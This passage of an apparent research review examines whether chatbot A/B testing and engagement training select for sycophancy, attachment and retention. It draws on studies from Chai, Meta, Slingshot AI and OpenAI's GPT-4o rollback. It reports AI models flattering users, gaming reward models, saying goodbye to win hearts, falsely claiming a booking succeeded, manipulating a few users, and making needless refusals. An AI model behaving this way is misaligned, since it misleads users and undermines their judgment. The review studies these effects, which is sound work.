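| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where the user was right. This is evidence against the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer flattery. But the results depend on who is choosing. HH-RLHF uses paid workers playing the part of users, and Community Alignment uses annotators from five countries in a study of diverse values. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open website, so it is the closest of the three to a product's own feedback. It also shows by far the strongest reward for agreeing with mistaken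 moral or personal claims.

Developers increasingly have a language model grade replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead the grading model to favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with grading instructions that either emphasized or played down each value. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had selected these values for their likely effect, so the result shows that such an increase is possible but not that it is typical. Values picked at random raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

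The largest effect required no training and came from placing a profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. The profiles and questions were synthetic, but many chatbots now remember their users. A company might decide whether to keep such a memory feature by testing its effect on usage. If usage rose, the company would keep the feature and the extra agreement that came with it, whatever the reason for the rise.

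Language models don't seem to be getting steadily more sycophantic. For a 2026 study of advice, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. The researchers found no clear trend over time in how one-sidedly the models supported that leaning. If companies are selecting for agreement, then on this measure, the effect doesn't appear to accumulate across model generations.

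### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known trials of sycophancy and its effect on people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and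 the other had to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows the effects of sycophantic replies relative to critical ones, on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

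Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more and rated its replies as better. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to whether they felt they were in the right.

A company that chose between these two chatbots by users' ratings would keep the one that made people less willing to apologize. But the experiments don't show that people wanted to return because their judgment had changed. They may have enjoyed hearing that they were right. The experiments also measured people's stated willingness to return after one conversation, whereas a live retention test would count actual visits.

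The main weakness of the study by Cheng and colleagues is the lack of a neutral comparison. They tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The results therefore show the difference between flattering and critical replies, and either kind could have caused it. The critical replies might have made people more apologetic than they would have been without a reply, while the flattering ones changed little.

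Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a comparison with no advice. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to give to a stranger or how much to invest in stocks. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat of about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

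The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and its tone was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their final choices differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and by 0.22 standard deviations less after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. Because of this sycophancy, 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further in the direction they were leaning.

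Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised useful points that people had missed, and that this outweighed its bias. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the participant's leaning with 77% of its points, had no significant effect compared with no chat (−0.03 standard deviations). Sycophancy thus pushed people towards their initial leaning, but at this strength only enough to cancel out the benefit of the information.

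Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, but their participants preferred a flattering chatbot to a critical one, while these participants preferred a mildly flattering chatbot to a strongly flattering one. Both results would follow if people like some validation but not too much.

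If the average user prefers a moderate amount of flattery, selection by approval should make a harsh chatbot more agreeable up to that point, but not make every new version more sycophantic. A chatbot that adapts to individuals, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could still heavily flatter the few users who reward it while giving most people the moderate amount they like.

The results may also depend on the task. In a three-minute chat about an investment, a chatbot can bring in facts, but in a chat about a quarrel with a friend, it may have little to go on besides the user's own account. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral tasks mostly concerned money and strangers. Neither study followed people beyond a single sitting.

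### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to versions of a chatbot that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship, for example by joking, confiding in the user or claiming to have feelings. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, which was long enough to see their reactions develop.

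To make the versions, the researchers found a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. They added this direction to the model's activity, multiplied by a number λ, which let them vary the behaviour by degrees. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, at 1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

They borrowed a distinction from research on addiction between liking something, which means enjoying it, and wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. The table compares versions with positive λ to those with negative λ:

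| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, averaged over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
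| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Participants came to like the friendly versions less and the cold ones more. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the friendlier versions, although most of the growth came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects.

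The increase in people's intention to seek AI companionship is the closest of these results to an induced preference shift. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, adjusted for people's answers before the trial, and asked about AI companionship in general, so the answers didn't just reflect enjoyment of one chatbot. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people talked to a version once and answered the same question a month later. The difference was only 1.3 points and not significant. The change seems to require repeated use, so a test of single conversations would miss it.

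The trial had participants chat every weekday, so it couldn't show whether their intentions would have led them to come back more often on their own. Kirk and colleagues did include one behavioural measure, by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. 44% of participants did so, but the friendly and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average.

The researchers also classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also talked about emotional topics. These estimates come from noisy individual trends, and the one-in-23 estimate was only moderately significant (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

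As with flattery, more relationship-seeking didn't always have a greater effect. Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1. On the same scale, the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. Across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Making a model friendlier below the peak, or less friendly above it, raises both users' ratings and their attachment, so the covariance in Price's equation should be positive on both sides. A company that selected models by ratings would end up near 0.5, where attachment is greatest, without having aimed to increase attachment.

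Friendly versions had higher ratings at the start and after 20 sessions, so short and long tests would pick the same winner, though a short test would exaggerate its lead. Test length therefore matters less for ratings than the theory of habit-forming versions might suggest. If actual use follows wanting more than liking, the lead might instead grow in a retention test, as it does for version B in the earlier example, but the trial didn't measure retention.

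### More use, but not more dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that measured how long people chose to talk to ChatGPT beyond the requested five minutes a day. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

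People with the engaging voice used the chatbot longest, at 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. But after the researchers adjusted for time spent, people with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than those with text (by 0.03 on a four-point scale) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.11 on a five-point scale). On these figures, a company that chose the most-used version would have chosen one that made its users slightly less dependent than text did.

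Adjusting for time spent complicates that conclusion because it may remove part of the engaging voice's effect. That voice led people to talk longer, and people who talked longer ended up more dependent. The benefits of both voices also shrank among heavy users, and as daily use increased, the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text.

Across all versions, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more, or using it more may have made them lonelier. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. The researchers mention the holidays and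 the season as possible causes.

The topic of conversation also had small effects. With time held constant, people assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent on the chatbot. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse. The two studies used different measures and comparison topics, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat personal conversation as simply harmful or helpful.

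### When agreeable replies are good replies

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be a good way to disagree. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) cites research on conversational receptiveness, which means showing that you have understood and considered another person's view even if you reject it. Receptive people acknowledge the other side, hedge their claims and look for common ground. Common tests of "social" sycophancy penalise chatbots for similar behaviour, such as validation and indirectness.

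Isley and colleagues studied replies to Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the top comment. They kept only replies that also told the writer so, including some from recent models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Replies that scored as more sycophantic on the usual tests also tended to be more receptive (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers then had a language model rewrite human comments that told people they were wrong, making the comments more receptive without changing the verdict. The rewritten comments kept the verdict 98% of the time but scored as much more sycophantic.

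In a further experiment, 200 participants compared original replies with receptive rewrites. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the rewrites of chatbot replies 0.13 points higher. They thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the receptive version. The pattern was broadly the same among participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong, so they weren't just rewarding support for their own side.

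This objection is strong against tests that score tone, and it suggests that some of the approval such replies receive is deserved. It is weaker against Cheng and colleagues' trials, where the two chatbots gave opposite verdicts on the same behaviour and a warmer tone did not change how people judged themselves. It doesn't apply to Williams and colleagues' results, since falsely telling someone that a booking succeeded isn't a receptive way to disagree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid much of the problem by asking whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

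Receptiveness and deference are hard to separate in practice. Isley and colleagues found that telling a model to be more receptive can also make it defer more to the user. They avoided this by first anchoring the model to its independent judgment and then asking for a receptive reply, which made replies much more receptive but no more deferential. Training on approval could also increase deference, because a thumbs up doesn't record whether the user liked being understood or being told they were right.

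## Language-model products improved through repeated usage tests

Companies often change their chatbots by retraining the model, adding features or rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They commonly A/B test a change and keep it if the product's metrics don't get worse. Some AI safety researchers argue that this practice optimizes chatbots for retention, whatever engineers intended each change to do.

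The argument is that an update targeting one behaviour usually alters others, since even one new line in a system prompt affects how the model handles every message. If those side effects were random, a company that kept only the updates that raised retention would in effect be running an evolutionary algorithm. Making a chatbot more useful raises retention but is hard. A version might also keep people by agreeing with them, ending every answer with a suggested next question, bluffing instead of admitting ignorance, or encouraging them to become attached to it.

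Proponents concede that this selection is weak. A test that ends in "keep" or "drop" provides at most one bit of information, and in 2025 they doubted that such tests had yet done much to shape how chatbots behave. Chai Research, Meta and Slingshot AI have published enough detail to check the argument against practice. All three openly chose versions by engagement or retention, so their records are better evidence about what such selection favours than about whether it happens by accident.

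### Chai's month-long retention tests

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company got people to stay longer. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and a small reward model picked the one to send.

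The reward models learned from what users had done after earlier replies. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

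| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so a company choosing by conversation length would have picked the worst model for retention.

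The gains in retention grew throughout the month, but this could have happened without the chatbot changing what any of its users wanted. Suppose an old version keeps 95% of its users each day and a new version keeps 96%. If both start with the same number of users, the new version will have about 1% more after one day and 37% more after 30 days.

Irvine and colleagues planned to repeat this process, using the latest conversations to train the chatbot and the reward model alternately. Chai also kept choosing models by live tests. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) reports that a blend of three small models had higher engagement on the app than OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

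### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The team tested the first seven mostly in-house and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025, with the stated goal of increasing engagement.

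Each cycle began with conversations that people had recently had with the current version. Annotators read a conversation, compared two possible next replies and chose the more engaging one. The team trained a reward model on these choices with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score the reward model gives a reply, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen reply scores one point higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of being the preferred one and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

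Smaller models predicted how real users would react, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team then generated several replies to real messages, kept the high-scoring ones and trained the new chatbot on them. After that, reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot further towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

This training was myopic because it held the conversation history fixed and improved only the final reply. Longer-term effects could shape later versions only through the tests that followed, in which the new and current versions each served about 10% of traffic for seven days. This process therefore resembles the myopic learner inside an outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, except that people also designed each version with engagement in mind.

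The team measured engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test, such as days, in which the average user engaged with the product. Depth is the total engagement per user, counting only users who engaged at all. The table gives the change in each for the eight released versions, and how often the reward model rated the new version's replies higher than the old one's.

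| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, users' messages | Reward-model win rate, internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% (not significant) | +3.5% (not significant) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.4% (not significant) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% (not significant) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
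| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% (not significant) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements, although only six rose on both measures. If each gain carried over to the next version, the changes would compound to increases of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. These are much larger than the roughly 0.1% gains that Kuaishou reported for its recommenders, perhaps because Meta's product was new and had more room to improve.

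The depth figures leave out people who stopped using the product, so a version could raise depth just by driving away light users. Breadth counts everyone in the test, so the versions that clearly raised both measures, such as V11 and V14, are more convincing successes.

Some of the gains came mainly from images rather than from how the chatbot talked. V9 let users request images, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth, essentially all of V9's gain. In V10 the chatbot began adding images unprompted, and they consider this the main reason for that version's improvement.

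### Why V12 failed

V12 won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on users' messages, more than any other release. In the live test, however, breadth hardly changed and depth fell. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the chatbot learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly for reasons that didn't matter to people. On internal messages, V12 won only 43.7% of comparisons.

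The team concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, but V14 won 68.1% on users' messages and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. A wide gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since V12's gap was 27 points and V14's was 11.

With V12, the outer loop corrected the inner one. The reward model's scores conflicted with users' behaviour over a week of live testing, so the team changed how it built later versions. Such a correction could also reward a side effect on users that the reward model doesn't detect, if the effect takes hold within seven days.

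The team tested both finished versions and training methods this way. It adopted one reinforcement learning method after that method raised breadth by 1.52% over another. Training on messages from conversations with the latest version, rather than older versions, raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. Nie and colleagues think training works best when the examples resemble conversations with the chatbot's current version.

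### What passed from one version to the next

Meta's training process starts from Llama 3.1, so versions of its chatbot seem to inherit data and methods from earlier versions more than weights, but these are enough to pass on style. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the conversation histories contained emojis from earlier replies, which the chatbot copied and amplified.

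This belongs to the second term of Price's equation, which covers the change between a version and its successors. A trait can become more common over successive versions even when no test or reward model favours it, so such a trend isn't by itself evidence of selection.

The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in V1 to 55.6% in V7 and 63.0% in V8, the last version with a published figure. All of this recorded rise came before Meta had tested any released version on engagement, apart from small trials of V2, V3 and V4. Preachy replies fell from 26.9% in V3 to 18.6% in V6, also before the launch. Annotators' choices and the team's guidelines are therefore more likely than selection by usage to have caused these changes in tone.

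The rate of needless refusals on users' messages fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15 during the period of live tests, according to the version-by-version figures. A chatbot that stops refusing harmless requests would probably get more use simply because it gives people what they already want.

The reward models' accuracy is some evidence that something was shifting from month to month. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time in the September data, but only 57.2% of the time in the October data. After the team added the October data to the training set, accuracy for that month rose to 72.1%. The new chatbot may have produced different replies, people may have talked about different things, or the annotators may have judged differently. This could be an auto-induced distributional shift, but the figures can't separate it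 from the other explanations, and they are based on annotators' choices rather than users'.

### Training on hearts

Nie and colleagues decided against using predictions of users' reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and farewells are common, so a chatbot could get more approval by producing more of them. The researchers used the predictions only to help rank the example replies that the chatbot trained on.

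Another team at Meta had already tested a direct reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI assistant would react to a reply with a heart. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions against a baseline, with at least a million messages for each.

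| | Baseline | Small weight on hearts | Larger weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |

Both new versions sounded more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

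Training for approval and choosing by retention can therefore favor different behavior. A chatbot that keeps ending conversations gets more hearts but may get less use, and Han and colleagues suspect that long-term engagement would fall. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Training a chatbot to collect hearts could easily break that correlation.

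### Eight cycles on a mental-health chatbot

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for people seeking mental-health support. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe eight cycles in which the company improved Ash's system prompt without changing the underlying model's weights. In each cycle, a team of AI agents analysed recent conversations, looked for habits in Ash's replies that seemed to be associated with users leaving or returning, and wrote new prompts. Clinical experts reviewed the new prompts, and one to three of them were A/B tested against the current prompt.

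Each test lasted about 48 hours, and the deciding metric was the share of users who came back the next day. The best prompt became the starting point for the next cycle. The successive prompts form a lineage in the full sense. A prompt can be copied word for word into its successor, whereas retraining a model may lose some of its behaviour. A run of the agents cost $66 on average and took about an hour, so the speed of the process depended almost entirely on how long users took to come back.

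The table shows each winning prompt's gain in next-day retention, both as measured and after Zhu and colleagues corrected for how they picked the prompt.

| Cycle | Main change in the winning prompt | Measured gain | Chance that it beat the old prompt | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First prompt written by the agents | +5.9% | 88% | +1.6% |
| 2 | Slower pace in first sessions | +2.5% | 82% | +1.5% |
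| 3 | None (old prompt kept) | | | |
| 4 | Slower pace and no jargon | +1.5% | 63% | +1.1% |
| 5 | Honesty over agreeableness | +5.1% | 98% | +2.6% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | +1.8% | 77% | +1.3% |
| 7 | More variety between replies | +3.1% | 92% | +1.9% |
| 8 | "Active identity construction" | +6.5% | 98% | +2.5% |
| All | | +29.4% | | +13.2% |

Only the winners of cycles 5 and 8 passed the usual 95% threshold individually. Zhu and colleagues base their case on the combined gain, which has a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7% after correction.

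### The winner's curse

The correction is large because of the winner's curse. When a company tests several versions and keeps the one with the best result, that result usually reflects some luck as well as merit. Suppose three prompts have no effect, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 3 percentage points. The best of the three will still show a gain of about 2.5% on average. If the company repeats this every few days and multiplies the gains together, it will report a large improvement even though the product hasn't improved.

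Zhu and colleagues corrected each result by pulling it towards the average for all 19 candidate prompts they had tested:

corrected gain = μ + b × (measured gain − μ), with b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average effect of a candidate (1.02%), τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects (1.88 points), and s is the random error in that test. In cycle 8, s was 3.07, so b was 0.27, and the adjustment reduced a measured gain of 6.5% to about 2.5%. In cycle 1, where the error was 5 points, the adjustment kept only 12% of the difference from the average. A second method, which simulated the selection process, estimated the total gain at 11.1% instead of 13.2%.

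The average candidate prompt was 1.02% better than the one it replaced. If the company had adopted a random candidate in each of the eight cycles, the gains would have compounded to about 8.5%. By this estimate, picking winners accounts for roughly a third of the 13.2% gain, and the agents' ability to write better prompts accounts for the rest. The split is uncertain because the average effect has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, but selection through the tests seems to have been quite weak.

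The company has no group of users who stayed on the original prompt throughout, because its policy forbids leaving people on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. Next-day retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, close to the corrected estimate, but Zhu and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because other things about the app and its users were also changing.

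### What the gates stopped and what won

A candidate prompt couldn't replace the current one if it did worse on either of two automatic checks, however many people it brought back. One check measured how often Ash's replies broke safety rules, for example by offering an unrequested diagnosis, and the other measured sycophancy.

In cycle 4, the company rejected a prompt that encouraged shorter replies because it failed the sycophancy check. Its effect on retention was acceptable, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the current prompt. Nobody seems to have intended the prompt to make Ash flatter people, so this is a real example of the kind of side effect that the argument about retention predicts. Among the winning prompts, sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%, and safety violations never exceeded 0.04% of messages.

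The clinical experts decided which prompts users could see but didn't write or edit any of them during the eight cycles.

Checks like these catch only the problems they measure. Neither one measures whether users come to rely more on the chatbot or increasingly prefer talking to it over talking to friends, so a prompt that caused either change could pass. Averages can also hide harm to a few people. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model that manipulated 2% of its users scored normally on a standard test of sycophancy.

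The winning instructions were mostly the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about retention. After eight cycles, the prompt instructed Ash to let users decide how emotionally deep a conversation should go. If someone complains that their dog keeps making a mess indoors, Ash should talk about the dog and not suggest that the real problem is a loss of control over their life. It should give practical advice when asked, and drop a subject, without another probing question, if the user doesn't want to discuss it.

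One of the two clearest winners, from cycle 5, instructed Ash to put honesty ahead of agreeableness. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one. The result is evidence that selecting for retention doesn't always produce flattery, although Ash's users came for help with their mental health and may value honesty more than people looking for entertainment do.

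The winner of cycle 8 is harder to interpret. "Active identity construction" might mean helping users build a sense of who they are, which would come closer than any of the other instructions to changing what they want. But it might mean something else, and the published excerpts of the prompt don't include it.

### Retention as a stand-in for getting better

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that retention isn't their ultimate goal, but they give several reasons for using it. The app records it automatically, while many people skip symptom questionnaires or drop out before the last one. Retention also responds within a day, while depression may take weeks to lift. People have to come back before a chatbot can do them lasting good, and the researchers note that people who used Ash more improved more.

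That last claim comes from *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026). Only 298 of the users completed a depression questionnaire both at the start and three weeks later, so the researchers also used a model to estimate depression scores for 23,813 people. By these estimates, depression fell by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users and 0.13 among those who dropped out early.

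The difference may arise because Ash helped the people who used it most. But people who were already recovering may have had more energy to keep using the app, and people it didn't help may have left. Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, because different kinds of use were associated with different outcomes.

A second study of Ash, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), found a much weaker link. It followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. On average, their sleep, relationships and life satisfaction improved, and they left home slightly more often. After the researchers adjusted for users' starting levels, though, no measure of use explained more than 1.2% of the remaining differences in these outcomes. Using Ash for ten more days was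 associated with life satisfaction 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The number of messages people sent predicted none of these outcomes.

Van Swearingen and colleagues also asked users whether they had special abilities that others lack, because of concern that flattering chatbots might inflate people's opinions of themselves. The average answer didn't change. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no comparison group, included only people who were still answering questions after four weeks, and relied on a single question. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI.

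To judge whether retention is a good basis for choosing prompts, the company needs to know whether a prompt that makes more people come back also improves their health. Even a strong correlation between use and health wouldn't establish this, because it would show only that people who come back more are healthier. The company could find out by comparing symptoms between the groups in its A/B tests, if it combined enough tests to make up for the low response rate.

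### How much information a test carries

Choosing one of n versions conveys at most log₂ n bits. Each cycle at Slingshot AI compared the current prompt with up to three others, so its result conveyed at most 2 bits, and eight cycles conveyed at most 16. The company tested only 19 candidates in total, which lowers the limit to about 14 bits. Even 16 bits can single out only one of 65,536 prompts, far fewer than the number someone could write.

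Noise further reduces the information a test provides. If a company starts out with no idea which of two prompts is better, a test that leaves it 98% sure provides 0.86 bits. A test that leaves it only 63% sure, as the one behind the winner of cycle 4 did, provides 0.05 bits. If Meta's verdict on each of its eight released versions were a simple choice to keep or drop it, those verdicts would provide at most 8 bits in total, and each test of a training method would add a little more.

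Reward models trained on users' behaviour can pass on far more. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million replies, of which 10% had received a heart. The most that each label can convey is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

or about 470,000 bits in total, nearly 30,000 times the limit for the eight cycles on Ash. Much of that will be noise or repetition, and the chatbot learns only part of what the reward model has learned. But large amounts of behavioural data do seem to help. At Chai, each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the gains hadn't levelled off at 24 million examples.

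Some products now learn from users almost continuously. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its agent on interactions with real users and can produce a new version every five hours. For the model that suggests code as people type, the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next one. This training produced a version that interrupted people less, making 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

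The comparison in bits supports the view that repeated A/B tests shape a chatbot much less than training does. For preference change, it also matters which behavior each process rewards. A reward model that predicts the next reaction provides a great deal of information but does not reward changing the user over days or weeks. A live test can reward such changes if it runs long enough to detect their effects, though it provides very little information.

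Two things weaken that reassurance. First, a few bits are enough to do harm if someone has already written a harmful version, because the test only has to select it. In cycle 4, a single yes-or-no decision separated a prompt with ordinary levels of sycophancy from one with five times as much. Second, SAGE's agents base their proposed prompts on thousands of conversations, which they read to find what correlates with people returning. Information about users therefore also enters through the proposals, which the 16-bit limit doesn't cover.

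Developers can also train on signals chosen to improve retention, which would put later effects into the stronger channel. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a test of a chatbot trained on signals from users' behaviour in conversation. For three weeks, about 6,700 users had the new version and about 6,700 had the existing one. The share who came back the next day was 2.15 percentage points higher with the new version, and the share who came back at least once within a week was 2.60 points higher. Time spent talking didn't change, so, as at Chai, longer conversations weren't the reason more people returned.

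### The missing measurement

Neither *CharacterFlywheel* nor *SAGE* measured whether users' preferences changed. Nie and colleagues recorded how much people used the product and how the chatbot's replies differed between versions. Zhu and colleagues recorded which users returned and how often Ash broke its rules or flattered people. The gains in both could have come entirely from better service, such as fewer needless refusals, pictures in the chat, or advice that addressed what the user asked about.

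The tests were probably too short for slow changes in preference to influence the results. Ash's prompts were chosen by whether people came back the next day, so slowly making people prefer an AI to their friends would have done little to help a prompt get chosen. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, the desire for AI companionship rose after a month of regular conversations but not detectably after a single one. Meta's seven-day tests allowed more time for a quick habit to form, but were still shorter than a month.

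Both companies already assign users to versions at random, so they could check whether a version changed users' preferences by adding a post-period like the one in Google's ad experiments. After both groups had used the same version for a few weeks, the companies could ask people how much they want to talk to an AI when they are lonely or need advice.

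## Incidents and chat logs from widely used chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in an A/B test, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of it and employees later described the decision to reporters.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built the update. Engineers test many small changes to training separately and combine the promising ones into a single model. The training includes reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct and safe and whether users like it.

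The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the ranking of posts on X, changing the weights can change which option ranks first, so a flattering reply that users rate highly can outrank an honest one.

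### The test and the testers

OpenAI's checks before launch included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, and a small A/B test that tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The automated evaluations looked good and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

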